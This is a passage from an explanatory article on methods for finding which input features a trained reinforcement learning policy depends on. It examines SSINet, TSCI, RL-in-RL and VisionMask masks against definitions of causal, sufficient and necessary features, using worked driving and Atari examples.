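# Finding the features a reinforcement learning policy causally depends on: self-supervised and causal-discovery methods

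## What does it mean for a policy to depend on a feature?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. Such agents play video games, steer robots and drive simulated cars, and many use a neural network that takes in a camera image or a list of measurements and outputs an action. People who build these agents or have to trust them often want to know which parts of the input produced a particular action. Some methods train a second network to hide everything in the image that is not needed to produce the action. Others learn a graph of causes and effects, or look for patterns in the agent's internal activity. To judge any of these methods, we have to define what it means for an action to depend on part of the input, and researchers use more than one definition.

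*Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses, for example, a simulated car that follows a lane in Duckietown, a self-driving simulator whose roads form a loop with turns and intersections. At each step the car receives one colour image, 120 by 160 pixels. That image is the state, the information the agent acts on. Many authors call the image an observation when it leaves out part of the situation, and keep "state" for the whole situation. The action is a pair of numbers, one for forward speed and one for steering angle. The simulator then moves the car, supplies the next image and gives a reward, a single number that rises as the car gets closer to the centre of its lane and points more nearly along it. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ +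 …, where γ lies between 0 and 1.

The policy is the function that maps the agent's observations to an action, or to probabilities over actions. Training adjusts it to raise the expected return. A feature is a part or property of the input. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) describes a state as a set of features, each with its own range of values. That description is enough for a list of measurements such as speed and distance, but it is harder to apply to a camera image. The car's image consists of 57,600 numbers. A person would group them into a yellow dashed line, a white edge line and background, but the network need not group them that way.

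Inspecting the network's weights doesn't help much either, because no single weight represents the yellow line. A weight multiplies a value that earlier layers computed from many pixels, and because the layers are non-linear, the effect of one pixel varies with the values of the others. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) attributes the opacity of modern models to the combination of non-linearity and millions of parameters. The reward also doesn't show which features the network uses. Duckietown rewards the car for staying in the lane, regardless of how it does so, and two networks could therefore get the same return using different cues.

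One response is to build policies that people can read, such as a short list of rules or a decision tree. Saulières calls such explanations intrinsic and contrasts them with post-hoc explanations, which come after the agent has finished learning. A post-hoc method studies how the trained policy's actions vary with its input, without changing the policy. Because the explanation is separate from the policy, it can be wrong. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation identifies what the model uses, rather than what people find plausible. It doesn't depend on how well the agent performs. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent that takes a bad action still counts as interpretable if someone can faithfully explain the reasons for that action.

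### Three meanings of "causal feature"

The claim that the yellow dashed line is a causal feature in the lane-following task can mean at least three things. It can mean that the line affects this policy, so that repainting it in the image while leaving every other pixel alone changes the steering angle. This is policy dependence. It can also mean that any good driver would need the line, or something equivalent, to stay in the lane. This is task relevance, and a feature can have it even if this policy ignores the feature. Or the claim can be about the simulator, where the steering angle causes the car's next position, which causes the next image and the next reward. Those links hold whichever policy is driving.

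The features a policy depends on can easily differ from those that matter to the task or affect the outcome. An obstacle in the road matters to the task and can cause a crash, but a policy trained only on empty roads may not react to it. A policy may also steer by a row of buildings that happened to run alongside its training road, even though the task never required it.

Papers on the subject nevertheless tend to conflate these meanings. Shi and colleagues write that their masks highlight "task-relevant information, which constitutes most evidence for the agent's decisions". This claims both that the information is relevant to the task and that the agent mostly bases its decisions on it. The task-relevant information and the information the agent uses may often be the same when the agent drives well, since it needs that information to do so, but they are likely to differ when the agent fails,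 which is when an engineer most needs to know the reasons for its decisions.

*Estimation of interventional effects of features on prediction* (Blöbaum and Shimizu, 2017) distinguishes the causal structure of the process that generates the data from that of the prediction mechanism, then connects the two. *A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) describes a structural causal model as a set of equations, each giving a variable in terms of its immediate causes and an error term. Causal discovery tries to infer from data which variables cause which. For the car, such a model would have equations for position, image and reward, and the policy would be one more equation, giving the action from the image. A causal graph of the environment can be entirely correct without showing which pixels in the image affect the policy's action.

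### Interventions, and where to make them

Causal inference depends on distinguishing between observing a variable's value and setting it, which is called an intervention. Zeng and colleagues write P(Z | Y = y) for the probability of Z when Y is observed to be y, and P(Z | do(Y = y)) for the probability of Z when Y is set to y. In *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, Eichler and Didelez (2012) define the simplest kind of intervention as forcing a variable to take a chosen value regardless of its history. They require the intervention to be an isolated change from outside that does not affect earlier variables or other variables at the same moment.

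Policy dependence concerns changes to the network's input rather than to the simulated world. If an engineer erases a road sign from the image just before the network receives it, the rest of the image stays fixed. Removing the sign from the simulated world also removes its shadow and may change how other traffic behaves. Input changes are also easier to make, because anyone who can run the network can feed it an altered image.

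Interventions also let us define sufficient and necessary features. Features are sufficient if they reproduce the action when the rest of the input is removed, and necessary if removing them from the full input changes the action. It is easy to build a policy for which features meet one condition but not the other, although in everyday speech "the cause" of an action suggests both.

### The lamp and the siren

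Suppose the car has a microphone, and its policy brakes if a lamp is red or a siren sounds. One controller operates both signals, so in all recorded data the lamp is red exactly when the siren sounds. The records therefore show only that the car brakes when both signals are on and drives when both are off, which is consistent with at least four braking rules.

| Lamp red | Siren sounding | In the records | Rule: lamp only | Rule: siren only | Rule: either signal | Rule: both together |
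|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Yes | Drive | Drive | Drive | Drive |
| Yes | No | Never | Brake | Drive | Brake | Drive |
| No | Yes | Never | Drive | Brake | Brake | Drive |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Brake | Brake | Brake | Brake |

The rules disagree only in the two rows that never occur. A million more hours of the same driving would not separate them.

Intervening on the input distinguishes the either-signal rule from the both-together rule. Suppose the car follows the either-signal rule and both signals are on. If we silence the siren and leave the lamp red, the car still brakes, so the lamp is sufficient. If we turn off only the lamp, the car also brakes, so the siren is sufficient too. These two tests also show that neither signal is necessary on its own. If we remove both, the car drives on, so the pair is necessary in the sense that at least one signal must be on. Under the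 both-together rule, the car would drive on if we removed either signal, so each would be necessary and neither would be sufficient.

A method that alters one feature at a time can miss a feature the policy uses, because that feature may make no difference on its own at the input being tested. When the car brakes with both signals on, changing either signal alone doesn't affect the action, even though turning the lamp red at a quiet crossing with both signals off is enough to make the car brake. Whether a policy depends on a feature can therefore differ from one input to another.

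*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* makes sufficiency and necessity measurable. To test whether a set of features S is sufficient, it holds S at its actual values, draws all the other features from a chosen reference distribution and averages the model's output. S is sufficient if this average is within a tolerance ε of the original output. To test necessity, it draws S from the reference distribution and holds the other features at their actual values. S is necessary if the average output is then within ε of the baseline, which is the model's average output when every feature comes from the reference distribution. This is stricter than requiring the action to change, because the output can change and still be far from the baseline. In the braking example, if braking scores 1, driving scores 0 and the reference is a crossing with both signals off, the baseline is 0. Keeping only the lamp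 at its actual value gives 1, which matches the original output, so the lamp is sufficient. Replacing only the lamp with its reference value also gives 1 rather than 0, so the lamp is not necessary. The paper concludes that a small sufficient set need not be necessary, because important features may remain outside it, and proposes searching for a small set that meets both conditions. For the braking car, that set is both signals together.

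*Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) defines necessity and sufficiency as probabilities, whose values depend on the cases chosen. The sufficiency of "the lamp is red" is the share of red-lamp cases in which the model brakes, and its necessity is the share of braking cases in which the lamp is red. Over the recorded drives, both figures are 1 for the lamp and for the siren, and they would be 1 under any of the four rules in the table. Over all four combinations of signals in equal numbers, the lamp's sufficiency under the either-signal rule stays at 1, but its necessity drops to two thirds because the car also brakes for the siren alone. The result also depends on the definition. The paper discusses an older, counterfactual measure of necessity from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which is the probability that the car would not have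 braked had the lamp been off, given that the lamp was red and the car braked. Under the either-signal rule, with the siren left sounding, that probability is zero.

One objection to intervening on features is that it can create inputs the policy never met in training, such as a red lamp with no siren, and the policy's reaction to them may reveal little about ordinary driving. Researchers have had the same dispute over Shapley values, which divide a model's output among its input features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recounts that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended forcing features to chosen values for almost all uses, arguing that conditioning on observed values confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred conditioning for risk management, because forced values test the model at points that real data never reach. The two procedures agree only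 when the features are independent. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose, and found that conditioning recovered more of the true features for scientific discovery with a sparse model.

Whether a policy depends on a feature is a question about the model, so intervention is the right test. A car that follows the lamp-only rule does not use the siren, even if the siren predicts its braking well. But a single intervention can't settle the question, because the altered image may also differ from real ones in ways unrelated to the feature. If a black rectangle covers the lamp, for example, the car may be responding to the rectangle rather than to the lamp's absence.

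### Granger causality

Some work on reinforcement learning instead uses the economist Clive Granger's definition of cause. *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (Granger, 1969) defines one series of measurements as a cause of another if removing its past values from the available information makes predictions of the other worse. Granger compared the variance of the prediction error with and without the candidate series. This comparison requires only recorded data, which makes it attractive in economics or ecology, where experiments are often impossible.

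A test based on prediction can report a cause where intervening would have no effect, and it can also miss real causes. *Data-driven causal analysis of observational biological time series* (Yuan and Shou, 2022) describes a variable X that affects Y after one time step and Z after two. If X is not recorded, Y's history helps to predict Z, so Y "Granger-causes" Z even though changing Y would not affect Z. Granger warned of such spurious causality when a common cause is missing from the data.

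The opposite error is missing a real cause, as happens with the lamp and the siren. Under Granger's definition, a series counts as a cause only if it adds information "contained in no other series used in the predictor". In the records, either signal alone predicts the braking as well as both together, so by this test neither causes the car to brake. Yuan and Shou give a similar example in which two variables copy each other at every step. Each variable's own past already predicts it exactly, so neither Granger-causes the other.

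Shi, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal-Spatial Causal Interpretations for Vision-Based Reinforcement Learning*, adapt Granger's idea to explain policies. They say that features cause a sequence of actions if the agent can "predict better actions" with them than without them, where "better" means closer to the optimal action. This definition includes task relevance as well as dependence. If a feature reliably leads the policy into a mistake, the policy depends on it, but the feature doesn't count as a cause because the policy would do better without it. Their formula for the comparison, however, uses the policy's output when the features are withheld from its input. This is closer to an intervention than to a forecast from recorded data, so it could provide stronger evidence than one would expect from a Granger-style test.

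### What "self-supervised" means

In ordinary supervised learning, people label the training examples. To teach a network to find lane markings, someone would outline the markings in thousands of images. The self-supervised methods don't need human labels. In their 2020 work on the lane-following car and Atari video games, Shi and colleagues let the trained agent act and recorded 50,000 states, each paired with the action the policy chose. They used those actions as labels to train a second network to mark the parts of the image that the policy needs.

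These labels are easy to collect and don't depend on human opinions about what a driver should look at. They record the policy's mistakes as well as its successes, and an explanation of the policy must cover both. But a label consists of only a speed and a steering angle, so it doesn't show which pixels produced them. It can be used to test whether a proposed set of features is sufficient to reproduce the action, but in the braking car example, both the lamp and the siren would pass that test.

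## How does a self-supervised mask pick out the pixels behind an action?

An engineer can check a guess about which pixels matter by blacking out the rest of the image, running the policy on what remains, and comparing the new action with the recorded one. Shi and colleagues used this check to train a self-supervised interpretable network (SSINet). For each image, SSINet outputs a mask that predicts which pixels matter, and training improves the masks until the policy acts on the masked image almost as it does on the full one.

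### Training the mask

Shi and colleagues train an agent, record 50,000 pairs of its states and actions, and then freeze its weights so that later training doesn't change them.

A policy network that takes in images usually has two parts. The feature extractor, or encoder, condenses the image into a smaller set of numbers, and the remaining layers turn those numbers into an action. SSINet reuses the frozen agent's encoder and adds a decoder, which expands the encoder's numbers into a mask, a map the size of the image with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Shi and colleagues train only the decoder at this stage.

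For each recorded image, the decoder outputs a mask, and the program multiplies the image by it, pixel by pixel. A mask value of 1 leaves a pixel unchanged, 0 turns it black, and 0.5 halves its brightness. The frozen policy then computes an action from the masked image. If that action differs from the recorded one, the training algorithm traces the error back through the policy's layers and the mask to the decoder's weights, which it adjusts slightly. The method therefore needs access to the inside of the policy network, not just to its inputs and outputs.

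Freezing the policy is essential because it could otherwise learn, together with the decoder, a new way of driving that works well on masked images. The masks would then explain the changed policy instead of the one the engineer wanted to understand.

Reusing the encoder doesn't deprive the decoder of anything the policy uses, because whatever the encoder discards cannot affect the action. However, the encoder may pass on information that the later layers ignore, so the decoder has to learn from the training signal which information the policy uses.

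Duckietown's *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Visual Policies* (2025), a summary by the organisation behind the driving simulator, repeats the claim that the framework applies to any reinforcement learning model that takes images as input. The experiments are a little narrower. In their code, which the GitHub account shiwj16 published as *SSINet*, the agents themselves use network designs such as U-Net and DeepLab-v3. These were developed to label every pixel of an image, so they come with decoders that fit their encoders. An engineer whose agent has a different encoder would have to design a decoder for it. The training algorithm matters less, and the experiments used PPO, SAC and TD3.

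Because one decoder serves all the images, a trained SSINet can produce a mask for a new image in a single pass. But training lowers the average error over the whole recording, so rare objects have little influence on the decoder. If an obstacle appears in 50 of the 50,000 images, those images have a thousandth of the weight in the average, and masking the obstacle badly raises the average error very little.

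### The loss

Training needs a single number to minimise, called the loss. For an image s, a mask m and a policy output π, SSINet's loss is

½ ‖π(m ⊙ s) − π(s)‖² + α ‖m‖₁

where ⊙ stands for multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term is half the squared difference between the policy's output on the masked image and its output on the full image. For the lane-following car, this means squaring the difference in speed and the difference in steering, adding the two and halving the result. Shi and colleagues call the principle behind this term "maximum behavior resemblance".

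A mask of all ones would make the first term zero but explain nothing. The second term, for "minimum region retaining", prevents this by penalizing every pixel that the mask keeps. The L1 norm ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the mask, which equals the sum of the mask values because none is negative. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

A two-pixel image shows how the terms work against each other. Suppose both pixels have the value 1, α is 0.04, and the policy's action is a single number equal to the first pixel, so the second pixel has no effect on it. If the mask values are m₁ and m₂, the action on the masked image is m₁, and the loss is ½(m₁ − 1)² + 0.04(m₁ + m₂).

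| Mask (first pixel, second pixel) | Action on masked image | Mismatch term | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.96, 0 | 0.96 | 0.0008 | 0.0384 | 0.0392 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Keeping the second pixel adds 0.04 to the loss and does not affect the action, so its best mask value is 0. For the first pixel, the slope of the loss is m₁ − 1 + 0.04, which is zero when m₁ = 0.96. The mask therefore keeps the pixel the policy depends on, but the resulting action is 4 per cent too small. This shrinkage is a general property of the loss. Near m₁ = 1, darkening the pixel slightly barely raises the mismatch term, which depends on the square of a small error, but lowers the penalty in proportion to the darkening.

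SSINet is trained to find features that are sufficient in the previous section's sense, and it replaces the pixels it removes with black. Its loss doesn't test whether these features are necessary, because training never removes the selected pixels from the full image.

### Ranking features by raising α

Shi and colleagues also use α to rank features. They train masks with increasing values of α, which penalize kept pixels more heavily, and see which features disappear. They consider a feature that stays in the mask at high values of α more important than one that drops out early.

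This ranking reflects how strongly each pixel affects the output. Suppose both pixels again have the value 1, but the first pixel's value sets the car's speed and half the second pixel's value sets its steering. The best mask values are 1 − α for the first pixel and 1 − 4α for the second, until either reaches zero. At α = 0.04 they are 0.96 and 0.84. At α = 0.25 the second pixel's mask value is zero, while the first's is still 0.75. The first reaches zero only at α = 1, so that pixel ranks higher. Its effect on the output is twice as large, and because the loss squares the difference, removing it takes four times the penalty.

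This ranking is more informative than the brightness of a single mask, where 0.96 and 0.84 look much the same. But it depends on things other than how much the policy uses a feature, such as the unit of measurement. If an engineer made the steering output's numbers four times as large and adjusted the wheels' response so that the car drove exactly as before, the second pixel would stay in the mask until α = 4 and rank above the first.

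A feature's size also affects whether the mask keeps it. Keeping a feature that spreads its effect evenly over 100 pixels adds 100 times the penalty of keeping a one-pixel feature with the same total effect, so the larger feature drops out at a hundredth of the penalty weight. A small ball will therefore tend to stay in the mask at penalty weights that remove a wide stretch of road with an equal effect on the action. The procedure ranks features roughly by effect per pixel, measured in the units of the policy's output. That may be close enough to importance for a compact object in a simple game, but it could mislead when comparing an object with a background.

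There is also no correct starting value for α. The example commands in shiwj16's repository use 0.02 for Duckietown and 0.005 for the Atari racing game Enduro, but the paper gives 0.04 for Enduro. Anyone comparing two published masks needs to know the α used for each, because one may include more of the image only because it was trained with a lower penalty.

### Why a black feature disappears

A mask that multiplies the image can't be used to tell whether the policy depends on black pixels. Black pixels have the value 0, so the masked image is the same whether the mask keeps or removes them. Since keeping a pixel adds a penalty of α, the best mask value for a black pixel is always 0.

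Suppose a car drives at a speed equal to the value of one pixel, so that it stops when something black fills that pixel. Changing the pixel from 0 to 1 would take the car from standing still to full speed, so the policy clearly depends on it, yet SSINet's best mask for the image with the black pixel is empty.

The mask can also miss features that are dark but not black. In this example, the best mask value for a pixel of value x is 1 − α/x², or zero if that is negative. With α at 0.04, a pixel of value 1 gets 0.96, a pixel of value 0.5 gets 0.84, and any pixel of value 0.2 or less gets zero, although the policy depends on all of them in the same way. Lowering α to 0.005 lowers the cut-off to about 0.07. A real network responds to pixels less regularly, but the mask will still tend to give bright objects higher values than dark ones, because blacking out a bright object changes the image more.

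Shi and colleagues ran into this problem in the Atari game Tennis, and shifted the pixel values so that black was no longer zero. In the stopped-car example, if we add 0.5 to every pixel value and the policy subtracts it before setting the speed, the black pixel becomes 0.5. Removing that pixel then changes the policy's output by 0.5. At α = 0.04, the best mask value rises from 0 to 0.84, so the mask now shows the feature that stopped the car.

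Even after the shift, the mask still misses any shade whose new value is zero. If the shift makes mid-grey zero, the mask misses mid-grey features. If it raises every value above zero, as in the stopped-car example, the mask misses no shade in the game, but a removed pixel becomes darker than black, a value the policy never received during training. An empty area in one of these masks is therefore weak evidence that the policy ignores what is there, and it helps to check first whether the area was dark.

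### Gradient maps, perturbation maps and built-in attention

Before SSINet, researchers mostly explained image-based agents with saliency maps, which mark how strongly each pixel affects the output. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced a gradient-based version for image classifiers that computes ∂f/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the network's output f changes as pixel xᵢ changes, and displays these values as an image. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) applied the method to a game-playing agent with two output streams, one estimating how good the current situation is and the other how much better each action is than the rest. *Graying the black box* (2016) is another early work on visualising game-playing agents.

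For the two-pixel policy, the slopes are correctly 1 and 0. For the stopped car, the slope is 1 even though the pixel is black, so a gradient map shows the dependence that SSINet's mask misses. Gradients are also quick to compute and need no training. However, a slope describes only the effect of tiny changes. A network that brakes firmly whenever a lamp is red may have a slope near zero for the lamp's pixels, because making the lamp slightly less red doesn't change the braking.

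Gradient maps are also often hard to read in practice. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) cites their poor quality as the motivation for its own method. The paper explains that changing an image in the direction of the gradient tends to produce something unlike any realistic image, so the map measures the policy's sensitivity to changes that have no physical meaning.

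Their alternative belongs to the second family, perturbation maps, which alter part of the image and measure how much the output changes. Greydanus and colleagues blur a region rather than use the simplest alteration, a grey square, because the network may react to the square's colour and edges. In Pong, blurring the ball spreads out its pixels and makes its position less certain. The score for a location is half the squared difference between the policy's outputs with and without the blur, measured just before the final step converts them into probabilities. To save time, they compute the score only at every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 blurred versions of each 80-by-80-pixel frame.

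The formula for that score has the same form as the first term of SSINet's loss, but the two methods alter the image in opposite ways. A perturbation map removes one small region and leaves the rest in place, which is close to a test of necessity, while SSINet removes nearly everything and leaves the selected pixels. Under the either-signal rule, blurring one signal at a time would mark neither the lamp nor the siren, whereas a mask has to keep one of them. Blurring has the advantage that the altered image stays much closer to what the policy met in training than a mostly black one does. SSINet, however, considers all the pixels jointly, so it can keep a group of features that produce the action only in combination.

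Blurring does not solve the problem of choosing a reference either. A black ball on a pale court changes visibly when blurred, so the method can detect it. But blurring hardly changes the inside of a large, evenly coloured area, so the inside would get a low score even if the policy responds to its colour.

Researchers also have to decide which output to explain. The agents in the Atari study have an actor, which chooses the action, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Greydanus and colleagues mapped the two separately and found that their most salient regions generally differed a great deal. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, the actor's map centred increasingly on the ball and paddle during training, while the critic's map highlighted the upper left corner, where the agent tunnels through the wall. A map of the critic therefore can't be used to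 explain the action. SSINet avoids this problem because its loss compares only the policy's outputs.

A third option is to build attention into the agent. The designer adds a layer that gives each image region a weight, and the agent learns the weights along with the rest of its policy. The agent uses these weights to compute every action, whereas SSINet attaches its mask from outside. The designer has to add the layer before training, so this method can't explain an agent that is already trained. The layer may also change what the agent learns and how well it performs. SSINet was made to explain trained agents, and it doesn't affect their performance because they still act on the full image.

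Shi and colleagues report that their masks are sharper than gradient and perturbation maps and score better on the measures they chose. Sharp masks are easier to read, but sharpness isn't evidence that the policy uses the outlined object. It comes partly from the loss, which pushes a pixel's mask value towards zero unless including the pixel helps enough to outweigh the penalty for it.

### From "causal" to "interpretable" features

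The paper's description of these masks changed between versions. Early preprints, titled *Self-Supervised Discovering of Causal Features*, described the method as giving causal explanations of the agent's behaviour. The final version, published in a journal in May 2022, is titled *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*. According to its abstract, which Duckietown reproduces, the paper provides empirical evidence of how the agent makes decisions and why it performs well or badly.

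Calling a feature "causal" means that it affects the action, which an experimenter can refute by changing the feature and finding that the action stays the same. "Interpretable" concerns whether a reader can understand the feature. The final abstract refers to features that enable "easy understanding of RL agents even for non-experts", but a mask could meet that standard while highlighting something the policy doesn't use.

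The final version's title is more cautious than its abstract, which still describes the highlighted information as most of the evidence for the agent's decisions. The loss supports part of that claim. Blacking out pixels intervenes on the policy's input, so a low mismatch term is experimental evidence that the remaining pixels, on a black background, are enough to produce nearly the same action. It doesn't show that the policy relies only on those pixels when it acts on the full image.

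## What changes when the mask must preserve behaviour over time or rewards?

SSINet's loss compares one action at a time, but many of an agent's actions depend on things that only a sequence of images can show, such as the speed of a ball. The agent is also trained to earn reward, and several different actions may earn the same reward. Two later methods change the loss to account for this. TSCI (temporal-spatial causal interpretation) matches the agent's actions and its predictions of future reward over whole stretches of play. RL-in-RL ("RL interpreting RL") lets the action vary as long as the reward stays the same.

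### TSCI's definition of a cause

A single image of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Designers therefore often use a stack of the last few images as the agent's state (four in TSCI's Atari experiments). Shi and colleagues treat the stack as a set of temporal features, each the recent history of one thing, such as a rival car's positions in the last four images.

Under the Granger-style definition, features are causes if they bring the agent's actions closer to the optimal ones. The error that measures this has two parts. The first is the distance between the agent's action and the optimal action, a*. The second is the distance between the critic's estimate of future reward and an optimal agent's estimate, multiplied by a small weight, λ. The second part is optional because some agents have no critic.

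The contribution of a set of features S is the amount by which hiding S raises the error, added up over the steps of an episode:

C(S) = Σₜ γᵗ [errorₜ(without S) − errorₜ(full input)]

The discount γ gives later steps less weight. Suppose hiding the car ahead raises the error from 0.1 to 0.4 at one step and from 0.1 to 0.2 at the next. With γ = 0.9, the car's contribution over the two steps is 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.39.

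Shi and colleagues then require every non-empty subset of the features an explanation retains to have a positive contribution, which is a demanding form of necessity. A single feature counts as a subset, so hiding any one retained feature, with everything else still visible, must make the agent's actions worse.

### Removing the unknown optimal action

We don't know the optimal action a* in most Atari states, so we can't compute these errors. Shi and colleagues therefore consider which features to discard instead of which to retain. If discarding a set of features doesn't raise the error, the explanation can leave that set out. They then use the triangle inequality to bound the increase in error without knowing a*.

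Suppose the car steers 0.15 on the full image and 0.12 on the masked image. If the optimal steering is 0.20, the error rises from 0.05 to 0.08, an increase of 0.03. If the optimal steering is 0.10, the error falls from 0.05 to 0.02. Whatever the optimal steering is, hiding the features can't raise the error by more than 0.03, the distance between the car's two actions. The same reasoning applies to the value estimates. A mask that leaves the agent's action and value estimate unchanged therefore discards only features whose joint contribution is zero or less.

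The training objective follows from this bound. With m for the mask, s for the stack of images, v for the critic's estimate and α for the strength of the penalty, as before, TSCI minimises

Σₜ γᵗ [distance(π(mₜ ⊙ sₜ), π(sₜ)) + λ |v(mₜ ⊙ sₜ) − v(sₜ)|] − α Σₜ ‖1 − mₜ‖₁

The last term rewards hiding pixels. Because mask values lie between 0 and 1, this is equivalent to penalizing every pixel the mask keeps, as SSINet does. The objective no longer includes the optimal action, and it is close to SSINet's loss with a value term and a sum over time added.

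Unlike SSINet, TSCI doesn't square the distance between actions. Squared distances don't satisfy the triangle inequality. For example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. TSCI uses Euclidean distance for continuous actions. For discrete actions it uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one set of action probabilities into another. With an unsquared distance, the best mask value for the two-pixel policy from the previous section is exactly 1 instead of 0.96, because darkening the pixel by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the mismatch and reduces the penalty by only 0.0004.

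Shi and colleagues collect training data by running each agent for 10,000 episodes of 64 steps and recording its states, actions and value estimates. As in SSINet, they freeze the agent, reuse its encoder and train only a decoder.

### How much of this is about time?

The decoder produces a separate mask for each of the four images in the stack, so the masks also indicate which moments the action depends on. In the racing game Enduro, they marked the other cars most strongly in the last two images and more faintly in the older ones. A method that matched single actions could also provide this information if it masked the same stack.

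The sum over the episode is just a weighted average of one-step mismatches, because each mismatch depends only on that step's state and mask. The agent reached the recorded states while seeing unmasked images, so a poor masked action at step 5 doesn't change the state at step 6. Errors therefore don't build up as they would if the agent had to keep playing on masked images. With γ at 0.99, the last of the 64 steps has about 53 per cent of the weight of the first. The penalty on kept pixels isn't discounted, so it is relatively stronger late in the recording, and an object that appears only towards the end is somewhat less likely to survive in the mask.

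Agents with memory may be an exception. The network diagram in the TSCI paper includes a recurrent layer, which carries information from one step to the next. If training also carries that memory forward on masked images, then hiding something at step 5 can alter the action at step 6, and treating the episode as a unit makes a difference. In the paper's formulas, however, the action is a function of the current stack alone.

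The value term accounts for future rewards only through the critic's predictions, which may be wrong. It can also bring in features that have no effect on the action. For example, if the critic lowers its estimate when the fuel gauge is low but the actor never responds to the gauge, the value term pushes TSCI to keep the gauge in the mask. The small weight λ limits this effect, and setting λ to zero removes it.

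### Redundant features

The derivation starts with a condition on the retained features and ends with a test of the discarded ones, but the two are not equivalent. The braking car from the first section, which follows the either-signal rule, shows why. Both signals are on, and braking is the optimal action. The example omits the value term and sets the distance between braking and driving to 1.

| Features hidden | Action | Error | Contribution of the hidden features |
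|---|---|---|---|
| None | Brake | 0 | – |
| Lamp | Brake | 0 | 0 |
| Siren | Brake | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp and siren | Drive | 1 | 1 |

A mask that keeps only the lamp reproduces the action perfectly and hides as much as possible, so TSCI's objective favours it. But the lamp fails the condition for retained features, because hiding it from the full input doesn't raise the error. The siren fails for the same reason. Retaining both doesn't help, since the condition applies to each separately. No explanation therefore satisfies the definition in this state, even though optimising the objective still produces one.

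The table also contradicts a step in Shi and colleagues' argument, which is that a set with a positive contribution must include at least one causal feature. The pair has a contribution of 1, but neither of its members has any contribution.

Making the mask small introduces a limited kind of necessity. If the mask keeps only the lamp, hiding the lamp as well would make the car drive on, so the lamp is necessary within the masked image. The definition requires it to be necessary in the full image, where the siren is still sounding. The two kinds of necessity coincide when features don't substitute for each other. Under the both-together rule, for example, the mask has to keep both signals, and both are necessary in the full image.

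VisionMask, a later action-matching method from *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024), also tests what the mask leaves out. It trains a mask for each available action and fills hidden pixels with the game's background instead of black. The loss trains the masks so that the kept region leads to the chosen action and the discarded region, shown alone, leaves the agent with no preference among its actions.

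The extra term can help with the braking car. Suppose the car brakes with probability 0.95 if either signal is on and 0.5 if both are off. If the mask keeps only the lamp, the siren stays in the discarded region and still produces a strong preference for braking, which the loss penalizes. If the mask keeps both signals, the discarded region produces no preference. But most cars have a default. If the car brakes with probability 0.05 when both signals are off, the discarded region produces a preference for braking when it contains the siren and an equally strong preference for driving when it doesn't. The extra term is then the same for both masks, so the penalty on area favours keeping only the lamp. Comparing the policy's behaviour on the discarded region with its behaviour on an empty background, instead of with an even choice, would avoid the problem.

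### Features that mislead the agent

As the first section noted, the definition doesn't count a feature as a cause if it leads the agent into mistakes, but the objective can keep such a feature. Suppose the car brakes for a red circle on a billboard when it should drive on. Its error is 1 on the full image and 0 with the billboard hidden, because it then drives on. The billboard's contribution is therefore −1.

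TSCI's objective does not include the optimal action, so it treats the billboard like any other feature. Hiding the billboard changes the action from braking to driving, a mismatch of 1, so the mask keeps it unless the penalty for its pixels is greater than 1. The triangle inequality still holds, since −1 is less than 1, but the bound is loose. It shows only that the discarded features can't have helped much, while the mask must meet the stricter condition that discarding them changes nothing.

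The objective is better than the definition for explaining why the car braked, because its mask includes the billboard. Eliminating a* made the calculation possible, but it also changed the question from which features help the agent act well to which features are enough to reproduce what it does. TSCI's masks are evidence about the second question, and the training does not establish that they show temporal causes in the sense of the definition.

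### Matching rewards instead of actions

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) object to action matching altogether in *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*. An image classifier learns to reproduce correct labels, so it makes sense to explain it by its output, but a reinforcement learning agent learns from reward and is never given correct actions. They therefore think a method that matches actions explains a neural network's calculations but not the agent's reward-seeking behaviour.

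In one example from Yang and colleagues, a car can avoid an oncoming vehicle by moving left by 0.12 or by 0.15, and both moves earn the same reward. A mask that has to reproduce 0.15 exactly may include details needed only for that precision, which they compare to overfitting. In their other example, two agents see the same falling balls and both move right. One is rewarded for catching balls and is going for the middle one, while the other is penalised for touching balls and is dodging the one on the left. Yang and colleagues say action matching would highlight the same features for both agents, because their actions are the same.

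RL-in-RL keeps SSINet's frozen policy, encoder and decoder. The program now computes two actions for the same state, one from the full image and one from the masked image, and asks the simulator what reward each would bring. The mask's own reward is

−D(R(s, π(s)), R(s, π(m ⊙ s)))

where R is the environment's reward and D is a distance. The highest possible value is zero, when the two rewards are equal. Yang and colleagues also subtract SSINet's penalty on kept pixels, α‖m‖₁.

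SSINet's training method can't optimise a mask to preserve rewards, because it relies on gradients, which measure how a small change at each stage alters the result. A simulator takes in an action and returns a reward, with no formula connecting the two. Even a formula wouldn't help much in the Atari experiments, because the rewards are only −1, 0 or 1 and don't change gradually when the agent's action probabilities shift slightly.

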